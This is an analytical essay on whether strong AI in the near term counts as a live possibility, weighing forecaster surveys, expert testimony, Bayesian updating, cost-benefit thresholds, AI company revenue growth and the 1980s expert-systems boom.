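# Is Strong AI a Live Possibility in the Near Term? What Surveys and Expert Conviction Can Show

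## The argument and the terms it uses

Strong AI is a hypothetical kind of artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds human ability across practically all intellectual tasks. Researchers have pursued it since the field began in the mid-1950s, and several companies now name it as their goal. Today's systems write software and hold long conversations, and they have begun to produce new mathematics, yet most specialists do not think that any of them can do everything a capable person can do with their mind. A common argument in public debate holds that this may change within years. Its parts usually come mixed together in a speech or an article. In order, they run like this:

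1. Businesses that sell AI are growing at an exceptional rate.
2. Research has produced results that most people expected much later.
3. Many of those who know the field best are convinced that strong AI is near.
4. Therefore strong AI in the near term is a live possibility.

A live possibility is an outcome probable enough, within a stated period, that a reasonable person should take it into account when deciding what to do. Someone can therefore accept the conclusion and still think that strong AI will most likely take decades. The premises also don't prove the conclusion, since all three could be true even if strong AI is fifty years away. At most they make it more probable, and the dispute is over how much.

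People who make the argument cite business growth and research results as direct evidence, meaning facts whose bearing on strong AI anyone can examine. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives an example of each. Superforecasters, who are people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue (current revenue scaled up to a full year) by the end of 2026, and the two had $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions, was about 2054. An AI system seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians have not yet formally validated the result.

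Expert conviction is a form of testimony. A patient who hears from a doctor that a mole is harmless relies on the doctor having looked at the cells and on doctors being good at this sort of judgement. In the same way, a listener who hears that a leading researcher expects strong AI soon learns something only if the researcher has reasons and is good at turning such reasons into dates. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives typical testimony of this kind when it says that AI systems are on track to automate most of the work of AI research and development within a few years, a claim few readers can check for themselves.

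It is also unclear who "those who know the field best" are. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, an early 2025 review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, assessed the views of company leaders, published researchers and three groups of practised forecasters, and found a different weakness in each group. For example, the leaders see the next generation of systems first but have an incentive to talk them up, while the researchers understand the technology but have no training in forecasting. The review still concluded, from testimony alone, that strong AI before 2030 was "a realistic possibility", which is close to the conclusion of the numbered argument.

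### What counts as strong AI

The definition of strong AI above sets a standard for what a machine can do and leaves open whether the machine understands anything or has experiences. The term also has an older sense, which still causes confusion. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, used "weak AI" for the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, and "strong AI" for the view that a computer with the right program "really is a mind".

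Searle argued that strong AI, in his sense, was false, using a thought experiment called the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to the ones he receives, based only on their shapes. He becomes so good at this that people outside cannot tell his answers from those of a native speaker. Yet he does not understand a word of Chinese, and Searle held that a computer running a program is in the same position. Critics replied that the man is only one part of a larger system, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, do everything in his head, and still not understand Chinese.

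Even if Searle wins that exchange, his argument gives no reason to expect strong AI to arrive late or never. He assumes that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. If he is right, a machine might do every intellectual task as well as a person while understanding none of it, and that machine would be strong AI in the sense of ability. Its effects on employment or scientific research would depend on what it could do.

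Surveys and companies often use three narrower terms. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues say that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The same survey defines full automation of labour (FAOL) as the point at which machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the common name for strong AI, and each survey or company that uses the term gives its own definition.

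Some of these definitions are more demanding than others. HLMI covers every task, including physical ones such as wiring a house, so a machine could be strong AI without being HLMI. Both HLMI and FAOL include a condition about cost, and both concern feasibility; respondents were told to ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines. Definitions of AGI vary more. One demanding version comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system that is on sale, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in it, and costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent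 human labour.

An estimate of when AGI will arrive means little without the definition it uses. An October 2026 survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the survey, says that 22.3% of the respondents thought AGI in this sense already existed.

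### Timelines, medians and tails

A timeline gives, for each year, the probability that strong AI will have arrived by then. Drawn as a curve, it starts near zero and climbs most steeply through the years that the forecaster thinks most likely. It may level off below 100% if the forecaster thinks that strong AI might never come. In conversation, people often reduce a timeline to a single date, as when they say that someone "has 2035 timelines".

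The median is the year at which the curve crosses 50%. The tails are the small probability of a very early arrival and the probability, small or large, of a very late one.

The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Grace and her co-authors ran among researchers who had published at leading AI venues, shows why both parts matter. Averaging the curves of the 1,714 people who answered the question on HLMI gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The second figure means that the respondents as a group thought HLMI was as likely to arrive by 2047 as to arrive later or never. Newspapers tend to report only this figure, and "researchers expect human-level AI in 2047" is a poor summary of it. The respondents also put a 10% chance on arrival in roughly the first four years after the survey and a 40% chance on arrival in the twenty years after that, an average of two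 percentage points a year.

Now suppose another forecaster also has a median of 2047 but gives only a 1% chance by 2027. Someone who saw only the two medians in a headline would think the forecasters agreed, but for anyone whose plans run to 2027, their estimates differ by a factor of ten. The conclusion of the numbered argument is about the near term, so it depends mainly on the probability given to early dates, and a late median does not refute it.

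Timelines also come with conditions. In answering the ESPAI question on HLMI, respondents had to assume that science would go on "without major negative disruption". LEAP's question had two steps. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year for it is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying the two steps gives an unconditional probability of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, though only roughly, because the figures are medians of separate answers. On this estimate, AGI becomes more likely than not in the later 2050s, several years after the 2050 date that most people would quote.

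### How far current estimates differ

The heads of the AI companies give some of the earliest dates. The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported in 2026 that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected AGI in 2029 or 2030, Sam Altman of OpenAI thought 2028 possible, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic did not expect it to take much longer than 2027. Some independent forecasters have since gone further. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. Academic researchers give later dates. The most recent ESPAI round, sent out in December 2024 but published only in September 2026, gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042, according to the Hungarian report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026). The LEAP experts' conditional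 median is 2050. Other researchers expect present methods to fail. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of the firm AiEnsured, told NDTV that transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots, cannot by themselves reproduce some realistic human behaviour, and that original data to train them on is running short. In the Cybernews survey, 52.4% of respondents said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% said that current methods are enough.

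Part of this spread comes from differences between the questions. The company leaders were mostly speaking loosely, and HLMI includes physical work, which Lifland and his co-authors left out. But LEAP also confines AGI to non-physical work, and its experts still gave a conditional median more than twenty years later than the date before which Lifland's group thought such a system might well exist. Differences in wording are unlikely to explain all of that gap.

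Someone can also doubt that present methods will lead to AGI and still consistently expect it soon, because new methods could be found quickly. In the Cybernews sample, 66% thought that AGI was already here or would come within five years. If everyone answered both questions, at least 18% of the sample must have believed this and also believed that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough. Presumably they think that the breakthrough has happened or soon will. The sample had only 103 respondents, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

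### Bayes' rule in odds form

People who have seen much the same news can disagree this widely because a conclusion depends on two things: how probable a person thought it beforehand, and how strongly the new evidence favours it. Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for changing one's mind in the light of evidence, keeps the two apart. Its simplest form uses odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, one chance for and nine against. The rule is then a single multiplication:

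new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Suppose you wonder whether your neighbour is away on holiday. She travels about one week in ten, so the old odds that she is away are 1 to 9. Then you notice three days of letters sticking out of her letterbox. You would see that eight times in ten when she is away, and perhaps one time in ten when she is at home, because she is sometimes too busy to collect them. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.1, which is 8. Multiplying the old odds by 8 gives new odds of 8 to 9, or a probability of 8/17, about 47%. The letters are good evidence that she is away, but she is still slightly more likely to be at home.

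In August, when she is away half the time, the old odds would have been 1 to 1, and the same letters would have raised them to 8 to 1, or a probability of 89%. Her porch light should not change the odds, because it runs on a timer and comes on every evening whether she is there or not, which makes its likelihood ratio 1. However striking a piece of evidence looks, it supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it would have been less likely if the hypothesis were false.

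Lifland and his co-authors used Bayes' rule to update a forecast of AI progress. They had a computer model that simulates many possible courses of that progress. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, then estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly thanks to AI. The forecasters took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speed-up that large by November 2026 less than a 4% chance. They kept only the simulated courses that matched it, which applies Bayes' rule because courses that made the observation likely survive in larger numbers. In the remaining courses, the median date for an AI that outperforms the best human research teams was February 2027. Adding an estimate of how small the speed-up had been in May moved that date later.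 The result depends on METR's estimate, which is uncertain: METR would not have been surprised by a true overall rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. The low probability the model gave to the observation may also mean that the model is wrong, and the forecasters spend part of the same post asking where it went wrong.

We can apply the same multiplication to each premise of the numbered argument. For business growth, the relevant number is how much more probable such growth would be if strong AI were a few years off than if it were many decades off. For expert conviction, it is how much more often experts become convinced when strong AI is near than when it is not.

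## What "a live possibility" means

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should move a probability. It leaves open how high the probability must climb before anyone should do something about it, and the conclusion of the numbered argument is a claim about exactly that. Disputes over the conclusion often go wrong early, because nearly the same words can express four different claims:

- Strong AI in the near term is conceivable: a person can describe it without contradiction.
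- Nothing we know rules it out.
- It is probable enough to matter to what people should do now.
- It is more likely than not.

To call strong AI a live possibility is to make a stronger claim than "nothing we know rules it out" and a weaker one than "more likely than not". *Words of Estimative Probability*, by the American intelligence officer Sherman Kent, gives the example of ten horses in a starting gate, one of which has three legs. Nothing strictly rules out a win for that horse, but its chances are so small that nobody at the track needs to plan for it. Now suppose that another of the ten is sound and has one chance in eight. It will probably lose too, but a bookmaker who has taken large bets on it should keep enough money to pay out. Calling strong AI a live possibility compares it to this second horse.

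"Nothing rules it out" is a weaker claim than "probable enough to matter", but the two are easy to confuse. Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* quotes a report that found no good economic reason to "dismiss the possibility" that this century will bring transformative AI, which is AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. By itself, that finding removes an objection but is compatible with any probability above zero. The expert review by 80,000 Hours likewise concludes that expert opinion can neither rule AGI soon in nor rule it out, which is a weaker claim than the "realistic possibility" it also describes. It supports the stronger claim with a comparison: if 30% of experts said that your aeroplane was going to explode and 70% said it was not, you would not shrug and board. The comparison works because 30% is a large share and missing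 a flight is a much smaller loss than dying. It would fail if only one expert in a million predicted an explosion, even though the experts would still disagree.

Critics make the opposite mistake when they show that strong AI will probably take longer than a few years and assume that this answers the argument. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes two camps talking past each other in this way. One says that AI could transform the world within a few years, meaning that this has a decent chance of happening and would be enormously important. The other says that ten or twenty years is more likely. Ord thinks both are right. He defines transformative AI roughly as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the speed of scientific and technological progress. His median date for it is 2038. He gives it about a one in five chance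 of arriving in the next five years, and according to the summary of a 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, he cannot rule out the next nine months. On these estimates, transformative AI is not ruled out within nine months, probable enough to matter within five years, and more likely than not only over a period that runs past 2038.

### Live hypotheses and serious possibilities

In *The Will to Believe*, William James borrowed the word "live" from electricians, who speak of live and dead wires. He called a hypothesis live if it strikes the person who hears it as a real possibility. He told his audience that belief in the Mahdi, a redeemer whom many Muslims expect, would be dead to them but alive to an Arab, even one who did not follow the Mahdi. Liveness therefore depends on the listener, and James measured it by the listener's willingness to act.

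In this report, "live possibility" keeps James's link to action but does not depend on temperament. Strong AI may be a dead hypothesis to a minister who finds the subject silly and a live one to an engineer raised on science fiction, but neither reaction bears on whether the minister should prepare. That depends on the probability that the evidence supports. The argument also requires less belief than James had in mind. A Princeton handout on *The Will to Believe* describes a live hypothesis as one that you might seriously end up believing after an inquiry. Someone who concludes after an inquiry that strong AI has a 10% chance of arriving soon does not believe that it will, but may still have good reason to prepare for it.

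In *Serious possibility*, Isaac Levi (1979) counts a hypothesis as a serious possibility for a person if it is consistent with everything that person takes as settled. Whether a hypothesis qualifies therefore depends on the person's knowledge, not their temperament. The person then assigns probabilities to the possibilities that remain. Levi built on Charles Peirce's older model of belief, which Olsson describes in *Knowledge and Inquiry*. In Peirce's model, when a belief is settled, there is no serious possibility that it is false, and so no point in inquiring further.

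Levi's notion of serious possibility is close to "nothing we know rules it out", which is too weak for the argument because it includes a win for the three-legged horse. Levi also required a rational person to use a single standard of possibility for all purposes, scientific and practical, whereas whether an outcome is live in the sense used here depends on the decision. His notion is still useful as a first filter. A person who takes it as settled that no method could produce strong AI by 2030 should give that outcome a probability of zero, and then no stakes, however high, would justify preparing for it.

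### The estimate of 1951

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies completed an estimate of whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia that year. It concluded that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the text, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the chairman, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had in mind. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20.

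No attack came. Peace was four times as probable if the chance of attack was 20% as if it was 80% (0.8 divided by 0.2), so by Bayes' rule the outcome favoured the colleague who had meant 20% over the one who had meant 80%. It could not count for or against the sentence that both had approved. The phrase also hid how much the agencies' estimate changed. When they returned to the question later in 1951, they judged that new developments gave "added emphasis" to the serious possibility, but a reader could not tell whether the probability had gone from 20% to 25% or from 60% to 80%.

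Kent and his colleague Max Foster responded with a chart that tied five phrases to numbers, each with a margin. "Almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" 75%, "chances about even" 50%, "probably not" 30% and "almost certainly not" 7%. They excluded "serious possibility" and "distinct possibility", and reserved "possible" on its own for important matters whose odds nobody could estimate. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the poets, objected that the chart gave language a false precision and that many readers would still miss the intended meaning.

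They had a point about readers. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey that found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions. Kent saw one problem with his own chart. An analyst who gives something important a 30% chance should, according to the chart, call it unlikely. Readers will take that as a dismissal, although Kent considered a 30% chance of something important "highly significant". Stating the probability as a number avoids this problem, which also arises when a researcher calls strong AI within ten years "unlikely" and a newspaper reports that experts have dismissed it.

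The 1951 estimate at least had a date. Claims about strong AI often lack one, and a probability without a date is not very informative. The 2023 ESPAI gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so "it has a 10% chance" and "it has a 50% chance" both report the same survey correctly. A date without a probability causes a different problem. Forethought's essay warns that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. Ord expects this to happen with *AI 2027*, a scenario its authors offered as an illustration but many outlets reported as a precise prediction.

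### When preparation is worth its cost

How large the number has to be depends on what someone is thinking of doing. Suppose that a measure costs C whether or not strong AI arrives, and saves B if strong AI arrives within the period. If the probability of arrival is p, the expected saving is p × B. The measure is worth taking when the expected saving is greater than the cost:

p × B > C, which is the same as p > C/B

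Suppose a ministry could spend 1 million on a contingency plan and a few trained staff. If strong AI came within ten years, the plan would save the ministry 20 million in rushed spending. Here C/B is 1/20, so the threshold is 5%. If officials put the probability at 10%, the expected saving is 2 million, twice the cost, and they should go ahead.

The same officials might also consider rebuilding the ministry's whole workforce around machines, at a cost of 10 million and with the same saving of 20 million. The threshold for this decision is 50%. At a probability of 10%, the expected saving is still 2 million, which is less than the cost, so they should not rebuild. Strong AI within ten years is therefore a live possibility for the first decision but not the second, even though its probability is the same in both. If the rebuilding cost 18 million, the threshold would be 90%, and judging strong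 AI "more likely than not" would not be enough to justify the expense.

B counts only what the plan saves. If strong AI would do 200 million of damage and the plan would prevent a tenth of it, B is 20 million. The rule also assumes the ministry must act now or never. If it could wait for a clear warning and then buy the same plan at the same price, waiting would be better. Ord doubts such a warning will come. He thinks the uncertainty will probably last until the events are upon us, when only the bluntest responses will be left.

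B may also depend on the arrival date. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Broad Timelines* argues that work aimed at an early arrival does more good per hour, because fewer people are doing it, the world will have changed less, and an early arrival would be more dangerous. If so, B is larger and the threshold lower for early dates. Ord agrees that governments and universities should hedge more against early arrival, but he suspects that people who already work on AI risk have hedged enough, or even too much.

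His essay shows how the same probability can be live for one purpose and not for another. He compares a government that ignores the possibility of AI arriving early to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He gives transformative AI about the same chance of arriving within five years, which is roughly how long a new book takes to have any effect. He once thought this left too little time to write another book. He now thinks that argument was weaker than it seemed, because there is still a four in five chance that the book wouldn't come too late.

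### Where people have set the bar

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky had to decide how much attention the Open Philanthropy Project, a charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, should give to AI. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at "at least 10%". He was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would yield an estimate of 10% or more, and highly confident that it would yield 1% or more. He admitted that he could not document the basis for this, which was largely a long series of conversations with three technical advisers who were also his friends.

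Karnofsky's 10% is an estimate for transformative AI, which he meant to be a wider term than strong AI. A system that sped up science enormously would count as transformative even if it lacked many human abilities. His estimate for strong AI alone would therefore presumably have been lower.

Karnofsky also did not derive the 10% from costs and savings. A 10% threshold would suit a measure that saves ten times what it costs. A funder who believes that a technology could matter as much as the industrial revolution, and that a modest grant could improve how it turns out, might reasonably expect a much better ratio. At a hundred to one, the threshold is 1%, the figure Karnofsky held with high confidence. This fits his own account, in which he wrote that without the 10%, AI risk would probably still have been one of the organisation's focus areas, but not such a high priority.

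Karnofsky's two figures also suggest an answer to anyone who says that nobody can put odds on strong AI. He himself thought the question had the marks of developments that are "nearly impossible to forecast", and Kent would have told an analyst in that position to write just "possible". But to apply the rule p > C/B, we only need to know whether p is above the threshold, and a rough lower bound can be enough for that.

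By 2025, the claim that Karnofsky had defended at length looked modest. In "'Long' timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short", a post in her newsletter *Rising Tide*, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner (2025) pointed out that a 2016 post had needed 8,500 words to defend a chance of more than 10% by 2036. In the years before ChatGPT, the dispute was over whether strong AI was a live possibility at all. As Toner tells it, people with short timelines said that extremely advanced AI might arrive within ten or twenty years and that preparation should start. People with long timelines replied that there was no evidence it would come in the next thirty, so preparing would waste effort.

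According to Ord's summary of her post, many of today's sceptics expect human-level AI in ten or twenty years. His example of someone with a long timeline is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. That is a 50% chance within about twenty years, five times the figure Karnofsky defended, though the two had different technologies in mind. Even someone who shares Erdil's forecast and disputes nearly everything the AI companies say about dates should accept that strong AI within twenty years is a live possibility for any measure with a threshold well under 50%.

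Not everyone has shortened their timelines. A commenter on Toner's post described a room of computational physicists who laughed when asked whether AI could soon replace them. One replied, "not in our lifetimes". The commenter thought that timelines had shortened mainly among people in technology circles, and that those people were underestimating how hard physics is.

Expectations inside those circles also swing. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that the forecasting site Metaculus put the arrival of AGI in July 2031 at the start of 2025 and in November 2033 a year later. An update 80,000 Hours added to the piece reports that many experts then swung back and began to predict an imminent intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI improves AI. A shift of more than two years matters a great deal to someone choosing between a two-year project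 and a five-year one, but it makes little difference to whether the chance of AGI within twenty years exceeds 10%.

### Does everything pass?

Most things we can imagine fail this standard, low as it is, and some people argue carefully that strong AI fails it too. The online essay *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* puts the chance of AGI by that year at well under 0.1%, where AGI means a system that thinks, plans and learns as humans do and needs no more examples than they do. At that probability, a measure would have to save more than a thousand times its cost to be worthwhile, and the ministry's plan saves only twenty times. If that estimate is right, strong AI by 2032 is not a live possibility for the ministry, so the claim that it is one has enough content for someone to reject it.

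The essay also reports more than 95% confidence in the figure, but the remaining doubt matters because the figure is so small. If there is a 5% chance that the right answer is 10%, the average is about 0.6%, and most of that comes from the chance that the figure is wrong. The average is still far below the ministry's threshold.

The complaint has more force when B is enormous. Someone who thinks a measure might help save humanity can set B at a million times C, which lowers the threshold to one in a million. The argument then rests on the stakes alone, and the same reasoning would recommend preparing for all sorts of remote disasters. A partial reply is that budgets are limited, so a measure has to beat other uses of the money. Karnofsky accepted this, and in his 2016 post he asked whether any other development might have a comparable impact on a similar timescale. The better reply is to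 avoid relying on enormous stakes. If a measure would save twenty times its cost, the argument needs a probability above 5%, and the evidence has to show that the probability is that high.

### Can the claim be wrong?

The other complaint is that the claim that strong AI is "a live possibility" can't be proved wrong. The speaker can claim to have warned us if strong AI arrives, and to have said only that it might if it doesn't. Kent thought that his colleagues used "serious possibility" because it seemed to mean something definite while freeing them from responsibility for it. *On the Accuracy*, another essay for CIA analysts, makes the same point about "possible" and "may be", which it says involve no judgement of probability.

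The claim would be clearer with a definition, a probability and a date. Someone quoted on the blog Astral Codex Ten defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gave it a 25% chance by 2027. Readers can understand what this person expects and disagree with it, although it's unclear whether "by 2027" includes 2027 itself.

But a low probability is hard to refute even when it comes with a number and a date. Karnofsky gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. If a critic gives it 1% and it arrives in time, the likelihood ratio is 10 in Karnofsky's favour. If it does not arrive, the ratio is only 0.99 to 0.90, or 1.1, in the critic's favour. Even if a 10% chance were correct for each successive twenty-year period, there would be a 59% chance of a whole century passing without the event. A long record of forecasts can show that a forecaster's numbers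 are too high, and some AI forecasts have failed. But for a single claim like this, waiting settles little unless the event happens, so anyone who wants to test it sooner has to examine the evidence behind the number.

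## Commercial growth as evidence that strong AI is nearer

Business growth is the easiest part of that evidence to check, because a company has to publish its accounts before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic published its accounts on 26 October 2026. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). An amended filing added the third quarter, bringing revenue for the first nine months of 2026 to $33.2 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

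OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing until 2027, so its financial figures still come from its executives and from people who have seen what it tells investors. One of these sources put its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $10 billion, compared with about $17 billion for Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

Most public claims about the two companies use annualised revenue instead. In the table below, Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 figures come from InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* (2026), and its later figures come from the company's own filing, as reported in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026). OpenAI's 2024 and 2025 figures come from its chief financial officer, as reported by Sherwood News. Its later figures come from her and from people familiar with the matter, as reported in Hindustan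 Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

| Annualised revenue | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $1 billion | $6 billion |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | over $20 billion |
| End of September 2026 | $71 billion | close to $50 billion |
| Latest figure | $81 billion (October) | $50 billion (November) |

When a company is growing fast, its annualised revenue exceeds what it has earned. OpenAI earned $10 billion in the third quarter, or $40 billion a year at that rate, but by the end of the quarter it was quoting annualised revenue of nearly $50 billion. OpenAI calculates that figure by adding revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, so a short period of heavy usage can raise it.

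Adding the two companies' revenues together also gives only an approximate total. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If a customer pays $100 there and the marketplace keeps $20, one company may record $100 in revenue and another $80. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) warned that Anthropic recorded the full amount, which makes its revenue look larger relative to companies that subtract the marketplace's share.

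Still, revenue growth has been extraordinary overall, though it has recently slowed. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. Its annualised revenue multiplied by five in the five months to late May and by 1.7 in the next five. OpenAI's annualised revenue was flat in October and November, and ended nearly 20% below the company's outlook for the quarter. Even so, if Anthropic's revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, it would multiply by 4.7 in a year.

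Capital spending has grown too. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, found that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% on a year earlier. The companies' guidance for the whole year adds up to $720–740 billion, roughly three times what they spent in 2024.

Adoption has risen much more slowly than revenue. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, as measured by the same Census Bureau question. Much of the revenue growth must therefore come from customers who already used AI and now use far more of it.

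People draw three conclusions from such figures. Growth may be a sign that AI systems can do more, since customers pay for what is useful. It may cause further progress, since the money pays for computing power and researchers. Or it may reflect a forecast, if investors are paying these prices because they expect strong AI. The arguments often appear together. CFG's *Beyond the AI Hype*, a report for European policymakers, cites sustained investment by traditionally conservative companies, along with technical progress and expert opinion, as a reason to think that transformative effects could come "within years rather than decades". But the three arguments rest on different premises and fail for different reasons.

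### What customers pay for

If we treat commercial growth as a sign that strong AI is nearer, we assume that customers pay more because AI systems have become more useful to them, and that systems become more useful by becoming more general.

There is good evidence that the systems have become more useful. According to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%. This measure divides what a company's customers from a year ago pay now by what they paid then, so Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. A firm might buy a trial because its competitors have one, but it is less likely to multiply its spending by nine for a product that doesn't work.

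Revenue still changes for reasons that have little to do with what AI can do. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters, although customers who pay less for the same model get just as much work out of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the company's weaker third quarter partly to a period when its models compared less well with those of rivals. People familiar with OpenAI blamed its flat autumn revenue largely on the poor reception of one model, GPT-6.2. A company can also lose sales because a competitor has made a better model, so the industry's combined revenue is a better guide to AI progress than the revenue of any one company.

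Generality is harder to establish from sales. A product can earn a great deal by doing one thing that many people need. Google's web search brought in nearly $200 billion in 2024, more than OpenAI and Anthropic now make combined, and nobody takes this as a sign that a search engine is close to doing everything a person can do. *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic's growth has come particularly from Claude Code, a tool that writes software. Software suits AI unusually well because a program can often be run at once to see whether it works. Large sales of a coding tool are therefore weak evidence of how well the same model would run a hospital ward or settle a dispute between colleagues.

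If AI systems were close to doing whole jobs, we would also expect the firms using them to be doing visibly better. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, compared with 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms that reported any effect on their profits stayed at 37%. This is weaker evidence against progress than it looks, because the effect can grow within those firms while the share stays the same, and competition may lead firms to pass the gains on to their own customers as lower prices. But it does show that AI companies' revenue can multiply without many more of their customers reporting an effect on profits.

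A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan summarised in September 2026, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180%, but the number of software releases rose by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Releasing software also means deciding what to build, testing it and getting people to agree on it. Suppose that coding used to take 36% of the time behind a release and that AI now makes it 2.8 times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. The total time falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77% of what it was, so the same team can make 30% more releases. The 36% is chosen to fit the result, but the calculation shows how a large gain on one task can produce only a modest gain overall. Strong AI would speed up the other 64% as well. A persistent gap between tasks done and products finished is therefore some evidence that today's systems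 are still far from general, although firms may just need time to reorganise.

### The expert-systems boom

AI has had a commercial boom before. In the 1980s companies bought expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist by applying if-then rules, which engineers wrote by hand after interviewing the specialist. The best-known system was R1, also called XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. It checked customers' orders and worked out which components each machine needed. Russell and Norvig, in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, report that by 1986 R1 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year, and that nearly every major US corporation had its own AI group. By their account the industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

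The expert systems industry then collapsed. The systems were costly to maintain, because every change in the business meant new rules that could conflict with the old ones, and they failed badly on cases their developers had not foreseen. The market for the specialised computers that many of them ran on also collapsed in 1987, when cheaper general-purpose machines could do the same work. Many AI companies failed, and funding fell sharply in what people in the field call an AI winter.

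In 1985, someone arguing that commercial growth was a sign that strong AI was nearer could have pointed to real revenue and satisfied customers. XCON, for example, did save money. But it could only configure computers, and building a thousand such systems would not have produced one that could learn a new job.

Today's boom differs in this respect. One model can write code, draft a contract and translate a letter without anyone having written rules for each task, and a new model usually improves at many tasks at once. Growth has also been faster, since the expert-systems industry took eight years to grow roughly a thousandfold, from a few million dollars to a few billion, whereas Anthropic's annualised revenue multiplied by more than 900 in under three years. This boom may therefore end differently, but the precedent still shows that fast commercial growth can happen when strong AI is at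 least forty years away, which limits how much the growth can prove.

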